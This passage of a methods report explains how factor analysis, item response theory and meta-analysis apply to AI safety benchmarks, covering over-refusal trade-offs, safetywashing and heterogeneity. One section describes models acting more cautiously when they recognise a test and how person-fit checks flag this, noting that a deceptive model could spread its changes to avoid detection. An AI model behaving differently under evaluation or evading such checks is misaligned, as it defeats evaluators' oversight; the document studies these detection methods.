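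The formula makes the strong assumption that two models with the same θ have the same chance on any given item, whoever built them and whatever the item is about. If this is false, one number isn't enough to describe each model, and an analyst can give each model several θ's and check whether the predictions improve.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests across models. In the invented table, the two near copies correlate at 1.00. The first test of harmful requests correlates at −0.95 with harmless requests answered and at −0.97 with agent runs, and those two results correlate at 0.85 with each other. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved factors that would produce these correlations. A test's loading on a factor describes how strongly, and in which direction, the test's results move with that factor.

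One factor accounts for about 96% of the variation in the invented table. As it increases, scores rise on the tests of harmful requests and fall on the other two tests. These changes largely offset each other, so the three models' plain averages differ by less than three points. Finding a single factor therefore doesn't justify averaging the scores unless they all move in the same direction with it. This factor would also be better described as caution than as safety, since model A has the most of it but misbehaves most often as an agent.

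With only three models, the 96% is meaningless, because two factors can always reproduce a table of three models exactly. Real analyses need a rule for how many factors to keep. In parallel analysis, the researcher generates random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in nearly all the random tables. Fit indices measure how well the factors reproduce the observed correlations. By convention, the comparative fit index (CFI) should be above 0.95 and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) below 0.06. A researcher can also hide part of the data and see how many factors are needed to predict it. These methods often disagree by one or two factors.

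### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied both tools to eight benchmarks. They collected responses from 192 models and kept 5,067 items on which the models differed. They then estimated one trait level per model on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results.

Exams for people often have thousands of test-takers, so 192 models is a small sample for so many items. In a trial, the researchers split the models in half and picked the 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, the estimated discrimination of these items was only 38% as high. The researchers then added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values. This raised the figure to 76%, and they used that version throughout.

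A single factor explained 47% of the variation between AI models and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88. Three explained 77% and raised the CFI to 0.97, although the RMSEA was still too high. One form of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted statistical models with one to four traits directly to the items. Adding a second trait greatly improved predictions for AI models left out of the fit. A third improved them further, by about half as much, and a fourth made little difference. They therefore treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion and three as a useful description.

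| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A classifier and a text-similarity model |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, and their results have a correlation of 0.89, so running both adds little to a comparison of models. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal, has correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with those two, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal strictness is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but is correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

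An average can therefore count one behaviour several times and cancel out another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show this with HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The average correlation between the three benchmarks is −0.18, and ranking models on 25 well-chosen items gave a rank correlation of 0.79 with the ranking by the benchmarks' plain average. When the researchers reversed OR-Bench-Hard's scores, the average correlation rose to 0.78 and the rank correlation to 0.96. But reversing the scores gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, so hardly anyone would want to use the new average as a safety score, even though it measures strictness very consistently.

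The names of the factors need caution too, and the researchers themselves describe them as summaries, not necessarily validated constructs. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, but the first falls under "truthfulness" and the second under "contextual harm". The contextual harm factor may partly reflect the scoring method, because AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks in the table scored by matching fixed phrases. This method misses some refusals and wrongly counts other responses as refusals. If such errors affect some models more than others, the two benchmarks will be correlated for that reason alone, which psychologists call a method effect. A method effect can't easily explain the truthfulness factor, whose two benchmarks use different scoring methods. Nor can it easily explain why OR-Bench-Hard scores move in the opposite direction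 from HarmBench scores, which follows from what each benchmark counts as a pass. Measuring how much of the contextual harm factor it explains would require rescoring all the saved responses with one judge.

### A single benchmark can contain several traits

The analysis above gave each benchmark a single trait level, but one benchmark may measure a mixture of traits. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for a general tendency to refuse harmful requests in the June 2026 data from HELM Safety. On three of the four relevant benchmarks, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, so there was too little variation to analyse. That left HarmBench, with 81 models and 398 usable items.

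HarmBench has plain harmful requests, contextual requests with a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and compared how well different statistical models predicted them. The best model with one trait gave the true outcome a typical probability of about 72%. A model with a separate trait for each of these three kinds of request gave it 77%, and one with a trait for each of seven subject areas did about as well.

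Copyright accounted for much of the difference. The traits for plain and contextual requests correlated at 0.79 with each other, but copyright correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model has memorised it. When they removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one in all five trials, but the second trait raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%. For the remaining 300 or so items, a single score loses some information but is a reasonable approximation.

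The audit also tested whether models with the same trait level have the same expected result on each item regardless of developer. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on one overall level, the two groups differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately within each kind of request, the groups differed on only one. The differences may therefore come from combining the three kinds of request, but the matching used the same items and could have hidden real differences. The test could also have missed smaller differences because it included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

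### Studies that found one factor, and one that found none

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, reached the opposite conclusion from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as lying under pressure, manipulating users and resisting shutdown. The first factor explained 60.2% of the variation and the second only 7.8%, and parallel analysis supported keeping only the first. Petrova and Burden compare this factor to the g factor, the general ability that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

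Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. None of the six categories in this benchmark measures over-refusal, and a top mark requires a response to be both appropriate and helpful, so no test rewards behaviour that another penalises. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the only judge for all the behaviours, so if it favours a certain style, models with that style will score higher on everything. Its marks correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters on 50 scenarios, which makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

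Petrova and Burden also cite an internal consistency of 0.978, where 1 is the maximum. This is limited evidence of a single factor, because the measure rises with the number of behaviours, and 37 behaviours with an average correlation of 0.54 will produce such a figure whether there is one factor or several. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a high average correlation can hide several dimensions. Parallel analysis is better evidence, but Petrova and Burden acknowledge that its result may be unstable when a sample has fewer models than behaviours. They add that developers may train for all these behaviours at once, which would make the scores rise together without any common trait.

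Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found mainly one factor in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. The first factor was 7.4 times as large as the second, above their threshold of 3. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was 3.3, which they call borderline. Both benchmarks score safe responses to harmful requests, so the results are consistent with refusal strictness being one trait among several, and they don't establish that safety as a whole is a single trait.

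At the other extreme, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found no factor worth keeping in a small set of results for 18 models. Their three main benchmarks were R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' work; InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent resists hidden instructions; and AgentHarm, which tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest model on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.89, but it resisted only 32% of the hidden instructions in InjecAgent and recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses.

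Eighteen models are too few to rule out a weak common factor. AgentHarm scores did correlate at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of harmful compliance under jailbreaks, after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge. So benchmarks that target the same behaviour can agree even when a broader set doesn't. *DeepSight* (2026) reports a similar lack of agreement in tests of severe risks. Eight of its 14 models came first on at least one test, and none came first on more than two. Counting first places is crude, since chance can decide the order of models with nearly equal scores.

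### Safety scores and general capability

A factor shared by several safety tests may be something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far safety benchmarks measure general capability. For 26 chat models, they combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score using the factor that explained the most variation (about 71%), then calculated that score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark. They rescaled the results so that higher always meant safer.

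| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Responses that people prefer | 0.79 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
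| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. A developer could improve its results on these just by training a larger model, then present the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Averaging all the benchmarks in the table would also combine scores that rise with capability and scores that fall with it. The WMDP correlation is negative almost by definition, since the benchmark counts correct answers about dangerous biology as unsafe.

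Later studies have found different correlations with capability. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between their general factor and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks. Capability would then account for about half of the variation in the factor. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily agents turn to dangerous actions, the correlation between safety and a popular chatbot ranking was only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top for capability but was among the least safe.

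Wang and colleagues show that the correlation can depend on how a benchmark calculates its score. Scores on MMLU, the exam benchmark, correlated at 0.71 with R-Judge accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe R-Judge records recognised as safe. The correlation can also depend on which models are tested. That second correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models the researchers tested. Knowledge correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios across 21 models, and at −0.16 across 40, though this difference could be due to chance.

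A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. More capable models may really be less likely to give wrong advice about a drug, and users benefit from this whatever the cause. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, since, as Ren and colleagues point out, a test that produced random numbers would have one. The correlation matters for judging what caused an improvement, such as whether a developer's new safety method worked, and for predicting which problems will shrink as models improve and which will need separate work.

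### Why the factors may change

Statistical tests for factors usually assume independent test-takers, but language models often share training data and methods, and sometimes an entire base model. The 61 test-takers in Zhang and colleagues' study were 16 base models run at different settings for how randomly they generate text. The 192 models of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family. If one company trains its models to refuse more and to hallucinate less, its many releases will create a correlation between the two even if they are unrelated in other companies' models. The effective number of test-takers is then closer to the number of developers than to the number of models, so the usual margins of error are too narrow.

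Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. When Wang and colleagues had results for only seven models, the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with its safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They then drew random groups of seven from the 18 and found a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, in a quarter of the groups.

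The factors also depend on which benchmarks a study includes. A study with five tests of refusal and one of honesty will find a large refusal factor, whereas a study with the opposite mix may find a large honesty factor. The percentage of variation a factor explains therefore applies only to the tests and models used, and doesn't measure how much of safety in general the factor covers.

Even if two benchmark scores correlate reliably across models, they may not change together when one model changes. In a primary school, children with larger feet know more words because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make their feet grow. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores may correlate because developers have so far trained against both kinds of request. A developer who trained only on requests like those in HarmBench could raise that score without changing the SORRY-Bench score,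 and an evaluator who had dropped SORRY-Bench as redundant wouldn't notice. *Position* (2025), a paper on using human tests for AI, argues more generally against assuming that a benchmark measures the same thing in models with different training. It accepts that a leaderboard can still be useful for comparing performance on a fixed dataset.

### Short tests

An evaluator can use fewer items if some are more informative than others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors. On models they had left out of the fit, the tests for refusal strictness and truthfulness were clearly more accurate than random sets of the same size, while the test for contextual harm was only slightly better. They also tried adaptive testing, in which a program picks each item based on the model's earlier responses. Estimates of the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench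 and OR-Bench-Hard from about ten adaptive items had 18–34% less error than estimates from ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on six benchmarks. Six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 in AIR-Bench 2024 reproduced the full ranking of held-out models with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random items worked just as well. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items were enough for a correlation of 0.90, which the adaptive method hadn't reached with 3,000. Random sampling is therefore worth trying before using the more complex method.

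These tests are useful for checking a model repeatedly during training, when running thousands of items each time would cost too much. They save money by leaving out items that nearly every model passes or fails, because those items don't help to rank models. But some of them may be the most important ones. If every current model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the test would drop that item, but a developer still needs to know whether the next model refuses. Spagliardi and colleagues also caution that an item's difficulty and discrimination are relative to the models tested, so evaluators have to estimate them again as models change.

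### Detecting models that behave differently when tested

A model that recognises a test could behave more safely than it normally does. Item response theory can help look for this because it predicts which items a model at a given level should pass. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of responses, even if its total score is ordinary. Person-fit statistics measure how unlikely a pattern is, and psychometricians use them to look for cheating in exams.

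Fonseca Rivera and colleagues created test cases by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, some only for their weakest category of harm, and some only for items with a trigger phrase. The researchers set the threshold so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by response pattern |
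|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 28 of 31 |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 |
| On every item | 11 of 31 |

A model that is cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model with a higher level of the trait, so its pattern of responses isn't unusual. Comparing the model's level on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate flagged 84% of these cases. Together, this comparison and the check for unusual patterns caught 94–97% of runs of each kind. A third check compares individual responses with saved ones and can reveal when a company has changed the model behind a service. One service's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, while repeated runs normally differ on about 2%.

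These rates come from about 30 runs of each kind, and the models were following an instruction, not trying to avoid detection. A model trained to deceive could spread its changes across items so that the pattern looked normal. The comparison also requires an earlier estimate that reflects the model's normal behaviour, which doesn't exist if the model has altered its behaviour in every test it has taken. The check also produces false alarms. If 5 of 100 models selectively changed their behaviour and the check caught 90% of them, it would flag four or five of these along with nine or ten ordinary models. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further, but on its own it is weak evidence that a model is deceiving its evaluators.

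### Adding up unrelated harms

A combined score can be useful even if we find no single trait behind the benchmarks. A home insurer adds the expected losses from fire, burglary and flooding without needing to know whether they are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values either way. Likewise, the earlier calculation of total harm on an imaginary service would be just as valid if its three kinds of failure were unrelated. Stewart and colleagues reject the idea of a single trait in HarmBench, but they accept that a composite can still rank overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes.

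An evaluator who wants to measure refusal strictness can drop either HarmBench or SORRY-Bench and lose little, but one building an index of total harm first has to check whether the two cover different requests that users make, because two kinds of harm that always occur together both add to the total. A test that is uncorrelated with the others should be the last one dropped, since no other test in the index can replace it.

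This defence applies only to an index whose designer has chosen a list of harms that covers the intended use and weights that convert those harms into a common unit. A plain average of whatever benchmarks are available has neither. Even a well-designed total doesn't show how a model behaves on any one kind of harm. In the earlier calculation, at the point where models A and C do equal harm, about 90% of C's total comes from helping with harmful requests, compared with 13% of A's.

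## Measuring how much results differ between tasks

Meta-analysis is a set of statistical methods for combining the results of separate studies of the same question. Medical researchers use it, for example, when eight trials of the same flu drug give somewhat different results. It estimates both the average result and the heterogeneity, which is how much results differ between studies beyond what sampling error would explain. An evaluator comparing two models can treat each safety test as a study, then estimate the average gap between the models and how much that gap varies between tests.

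### One true difference or many

A meta-analyst first puts every study's result on a common scale, usually log-odds for pass rates. On the first test of harmful requests in the invented table, model A passes 98% of items, or 49 for every failure, and model C passes 80%, or 4 for every failure. A's odds are 12.25 times C's, so the difference in their log-odds is the natural logarithm of 12.25, about 2.5. A positive difference favours A, a negative one favours C, and zero means their pass rates are equal.

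Each difference also needs a variance, the square of its standard error. For log-odds, this is the sum of one divided by each count of passes and failures. With 200 items, A has 196 passes and 4 failures and C has 160 and 40, so the variance is 1/196 + 1/4 + 1/160 + 1/40, or 0.29, and the standard error is 0.54. (This treats the two models' results as independent. Since both took the same items, records of individual responses would allow a more exact figure.)

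| Test | A | C | Difference in log-odds | Standard error | Weight, common-effect | Weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 98 | 80 | 2.51 | 0.54 | 18% | 25% |
| Harmful requests 2 | 96 | 78 | 1.91 | 0.40 | 32% | 25% |
| Harmless requests answered | 60 | 95 | −2.54 | 0.36 | 41% | 25% |
| Agent runs without misconduct | 90 | 99 | −2.40 | 0.75 | 9% | 24% |

A common-effect model, which many authors call a fixed-effect model, assumes that there is one true difference and that the results vary only by chance. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, compare this to several people measuring the height of one wall. The best estimate weights each result y by the inverse of its variance v:

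mean = Σwy / Σw, where w = 1/v.

For A and C, the mean is −0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.63 to 0.26. This looks like a fairly precise finding that the two models are about equal.

A random-effects model assumes that each test has its own true difference, and that these differences vary around a mean μ with a standard deviation of τ. Brini and Leung compare this to measuring depression in different clinics, whose patients really do differ. The weights become 1/(v + τ²). The mean for A and C is now −0.11, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9 to 2.6. When there are few studies, Brini and Leung recommend the Hartung-Knapp method, which allows for the uncertainty in τ². It widens the interval further, to between −4.6 and 4.4.

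Models A and C are nearly equal on either average, but not on any of the four tests. A's odds of acceptable behaviour are about seven times C's on one test of harmful requests and about twelve times C's on the other. On the remaining two tests, C's odds are eleven to thirteen times A's.

The random-effects weights are almost equal because τ² is much larger than any of the variances. The mean is therefore close to the plain average of the four differences, and the near copies still get half the weight. In both models, the weights depend on how precisely each test measures the difference, not on an estimand.

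### How much the results vary

The oldest test for heterogeneity is Cochran's Q, the weighted sum of squared distances from the common-effect mean:

Q = Σw(y − mean)².

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) uses Q to check whether an effect varies between versions of an experiment. According to the study, if all the true effects are equal, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of results. With four tests, Q would then average 3 and exceed 11.3 only 1% of the time. For A and C, Q is 105.6, so chance can't explain the differences between the tests.

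Q measures how strong the evidence for heterogeneity is, not how large the heterogeneity is. It often misses real differences when there are few studies, and picks up trivial ones when there are many large studies. (A different test, for yes/no outcomes on matched items, has the same name. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* uses that one to compare how often five chatbots gave unsafe answers.)

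The amount of heterogeneity is τ², the variance of the true differences. A common estimate, by Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird, takes the excess of Q over its expected value and converts it to the scale of the results:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw),

where k is the number of tests. If the result is negative, the analyst sets it to zero. For A and C, τ² is 102.6/13.4, or 7.6, so τ is about 2.8. A typical test's true difference is therefore about 2.8 log-odds from the mean, which corresponds to a factor of about 16 in the odds.

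The figure that most papers report is I², the share of the observed variation that sampling error doesn't explain:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q.

For A and C, I² is 97%. Because I² is a share, it depends on the size of the tests as well as on how much the true difference between the models varies from test to test. Suppose one model passes about 94% of items and another about 85%, a difference of 1.0 in log-odds, and τ is only 0.2. On nearly every test, the first model's odds of passing an item would be between 1.8 and 4 times the second's. I² would be around 24% with 200 items per test. With 20,000 items per test it would be around 97%, as it is for A and C, although the first model would be better on practically every test.

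### Prediction intervals

A confidence interval around the mean shrinks as studies accumulate, even if the studies disagree. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true result of a new, similar study is expected to fall:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the mean and t comes from Student's t distribution. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012), in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, illustrate the difference with eight trials of amantadine, a drug for preventing flu. On average, the drug cut the odds of flu to 0.34 times the odds without it, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.53. The prediction interval ran from 0.11 to 1.04, so a new trial could find a large benefit or none.

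For A and C, the square root is 3.1. Guddat and colleagues' formula uses k − 2 degrees of freedom, which is 2 here, so t is 4.3 and the interval runs from about −13.5 to 13.2. At either end, one model's odds would be hundreds of thousands of times the other's. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, follow a newer recommendation of k − 1 degrees of freedom, which narrows the interval to roughly −10 to 10. In practice both intervals mean the same thing: these four tests put no useful limit on how A and C would compare on a fifth. (In percentage points instead of log-odds, the first formula gives an interval from −109 to 105, although a difference between two pass rates can't exceed 100.)

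Siemens and colleagues suggest also reporting what proportion of comparable studies would show an effect large enough to matter. In a review of 16 trials, care from the same midwife or small team throughout pregnancy reduced the risk of a caesarean by 9% on average. They estimated that the risk would fall by at least 20% in 9.4% of comparable studies and rise by at least 25% in 0.2%. If a doubling of the odds counts as a difference that matters, the same calculation for the invented models suggests that A would be clearly ahead on about 41% of comparable tests, C on 43%, and neither on the remaining 16%. These figures are more useful to a reader than the mean, but they rely on the same uncertain estimate of τ² and on the assumption that the true differences follow a bell-shaped curve.

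### When it makes sense to combine results

Researchers have disagreed about whether studies are too different to combine since meta-analysis began. The American statistician Gene Glass introduced the term in 1976, and a year later he and Mary Lee Smith pooled several hundred studies of psychotherapy, covering many kinds of therapy, patient and outcome. Critics objected that this mixed apples and oranges, and Glass replied that mixing them makes sense for somebody who wants to study fruit.

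Brini and Leung defend pooling on similar grounds. They argue that a review of remote care for chronic illness could combine studies of diabetes with studies of lung disease, because someone deciding whether to fund remote care needs to know its general effect. The reviewer can then check whether the effect varies by disease. The decision to pool should depend on the question, not on how much the results turn out to vary.

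This defence works if somebody needs the answer to the broad question. A health service can buy remote care for all its patients at once, so the average effect matters to it. The average of the four differences between A and C is much less useful. It assumes roughly the same unrealistic mix of work as the plain average of their scores, and it is expressed as a ratio of odds instead of a number of failures.

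*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes the more basic objection that DerSimonian and Laird described each study as a random draw from a "population of potential studies" without explaining what that population is or why the studies at hand should be a random sample from it. It adds that they didn't explain why a doctor should care about a mean across studies, when the mean across patients is what matters. But *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis of how people react to artificial agents, maintains that the random-effects framework ensures that results generalise to a broader population of studies. The first paper is more convincing, because the formula assumes random sampling and can't make up for its absence. The objection applies equally to a mean across benchmarks.

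Researchers also disagree about cut-offs. Some refuse to pool results if I² is above a set value, often 50%. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), a study of compressed language models, committed in advance to treating a pooled estimate across models as confirmatory only if I² was below 50% and τ was at most 0.058. Ferreira, Câmara and colleagues argue against such rules in *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis* (2026). They point out that the Cochrane Handbook, the standard guide to medical reviews, gives overlapping bands for I² (30–60%, 50–90% and so on), and that the developers of I² never intended it to decide whether to pool. In the earlier example of two models with τ at 0.2, a 50% cut-off would allow pooling with 200 items per test but forbid it with 20,000, which supports their argument. A limit on τ avoids this problem. *Steering Under Compression* based its τ limit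 on a calculation of what the study could detect, which is easier to defend than a round number.

Ferreira and colleagues, Siemens and colleagues, and Brini and Leung all prefer the prediction interval to I² because it uses the same units as the result and shows whether the effect might change direction. They give different advice for small collections of studies. Brini and Leung recommend reporting the interval routinely only when there are at least about ten studies, and using a resampling method when there are fewer. Most leaderboards fall below that threshold because they have fewer than ten benchmarks.

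### Explaining the differences

If results vary a lot, finding out why is often more useful. A moderator is a feature of the studies that changes the size or direction of the effect. The simplest way to check for one is to split the studies into groups and calculate Q within each.

In the invented table, an obvious moderator is whether the test consists of harmful requests. The two tests of harmful requests have a mean difference of 2.1, and the other two have a mean difference of −2.5. Q is 0.8 within the first group and 0.03 within the second, so nearly all of the original 105.6 comes from the gap between the groups. The estimate of τ² is zero within each group. Two averages therefore describe the data well, whereas a single average described them badly. A's odds are about eight times C's on harmful requests, and C's are about twelve times A's on the other two tests.

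The good fit is weaker evidence for this grouping than it seems. There are seven ways to split four tests into two groups, and an evaluator who tries them all after seeing the results will usually find one that looks good. It makes sense to group the first two tests because they are near copies. There is less reason to group the other two, since answering harmless requests and avoiding misconduct as an agent are different behaviours. With only two tests, C's similar advantage on both may be a coincidence.

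Meta-regression extends the idea to moderators that are quantities, and to several moderators at once. The analyst fits

true difference = β₀ + β₁x + remaining variation,

where x could be the number of attempts an attacker gets or the length of an agent's task. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the difference between the models for each unit of x. If the moderator explains much of the heterogeneity, the remaining τ² will be much smaller than before. Brini and Leung cite a rule of thumb of at least ten studies for each moderator. They also warn that such comparisons are observational, even if every study was a randomised experiment, because nobody assigned the moderator at random. Benchmarks with longer tasks may also have different judges, and meta-regression may not be able to separate the two.

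Unlike doctors, evaluators can often change one feature of a test and run it again. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised measured safety by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark BBQ and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It lowered accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU by 9.2 points. Because the questions were the same, their content can't explain these changes. But a program graded the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the free-text ones, so the measured effect combines the change in format with the change in scoring method.

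The type of data can also act as a moderator. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* collected about ten million responses to unsafe medical orders. Models gave potentially harmful responses in 8.1% of cases drawn from written case descriptions and 30.0% of cases drawn from a real-world dataset. A protective measure reduced these rates by 3.4 and 22.1 percentage points, respectively. Over all the data, the reduction was 6.5 points, with a very narrow confidence interval of 6.4 to 6.5, but that figure describes neither dataset. How much the two reductions differ also depends on the scale. The second is 6.5 times the first in percentage points, but only about 2.3 times in log-odds.

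### What carries over to safety tests

A random-effects mean describes a population of tasks only if the tests represent that population, and nobody picks safety benchmarks at random. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) grouped the prompts of safety benchmarks by meaning and found both gaps and redundancies. (It calls itself a meta-analysis but doesn't pool any results.) If three of five benchmarks cover the same kind of request, τ² will probably be too small and the prediction interval too narrow for untested tasks.

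Many statisticians require only exchangeability, which is a weaker assumption than random sampling. It means that, before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect one task to differ from another in a particular direction. Trials of one drug in eight similar hospitals may meet this assumption, but the tests in the invented table don't, because anyone who knows that A is a cautious model would expect it to beat C on harmful requests and lose on harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same trade-off in real models. The assumption is more believable within a group of similar tests, such as several tests of harmful requests on different subjects.

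Even there, it can fail once evaluators know more. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average score of 73.2% across 20 models and ten areas of harm. The six best models all averaged above 83%, but none of them behaved safely most of the time on privacy and impersonation. An evaluator who knows this and expects a new test to involve impersonation shouldn't treat that test as another draw from the same distribution.

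Standard meta-analysis also assumes that the studies' errors are independent, which is plausible when different doctors treat different patients. Safety benchmarks often share a judge, and some share items. If the judge is biased against one model, all those results shift in the same direction, so they agree and τ² is low because of a shared error. Comparisons between pairs of models aren't independent either when they share a model, since model A's results are used to compare it with both B and C.

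A three-level model can deal with some of this. The meta-analysis of reactions to artificial agents used one because many of its studies reported several results. Such a model separates sampling error, variation between results within a study, and variation between studies. For safety tests, the levels could be items, benchmarks and kinds of task, so that two nearly identical benchmarks would count for little more than one. The model can't detect an error that all the benchmarks share, because it causes no variation at any level.

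The small number of tasks is the hardest problem to fix. For A and C, the estimate of τ is 2.8, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 10. More items per test would barely narrow this interval, because sampling error contributes very little to its width. Leaving out one test at a time moves the random-effects mean between −1.0 and 0.7, so which model does better overall depends on which test is left out. A Bayesian random-effects model can use outside evidence about τ, but with four tests the result will depend heavily on that evidence.

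Gringras found a similar lack of precision in real data. He tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work on a task. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the scaffold explained 0.5%. Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite of the four benchmarks at 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 means the composite can't separate models consistently and 1 means it does so perfectly. The study's more than 60,000 scored responses did little to narrow this interval because they came from only six models and four benchmarks.

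The averages also combined opposite effects. One scaffold, which splits a question among several copies of a model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points overall. On the sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

### Published meta-analyses of language models

Meta-analyses that pool refusal rates, jailbreak results or agent misconduct are hard to find. The nearest published example on a safety question concerns persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates of the difference in persuasiveness between models and people, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, and I² was 76%. If the 12 estimates were equally precise, these figures would imply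 a prediction interval of very roughly −0.2 to 0.3. Models could therefore be somewhat better than people in some settings and somewhat worse in others, even with no difference on average. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Hölbling and colleagues tested three possible moderators separately and found no clear effect of the model, the subject or the form of conversation. A regression with all three explained 82% of the variation between studies, but it estimated five coefficients from only 12 results, and the rule of thumb would require about 50. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models. The researchers warn that the fit may be an artefact of having so few studies.

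*AutoSynthesis* (2026), a system that uses AI agents to do meta-analyses, repeated the work and got an average of 0.143 in the models' favour. The average stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16 when any one study was left out. The gap between 0.02 and 0.143 must therefore come from broader choices, such as which studies to include and how to calculate their effects, and dropping one study at a time can't show how much those choices matter.

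Meta-analyses of capability are more common and also report high heterogeneity. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* pooled 39 studies and found an average accuracy of 63.7% (confidence interval 60.3% to 67.1%). The prediction interval ran from 29.7% to 91.7%, and I² was 91.5%. A low I² can be uninformative. For one chatbot, Copilot, I² was only 24.9%, but the confidence interval for its average accuracy ran from 14% to 100%.

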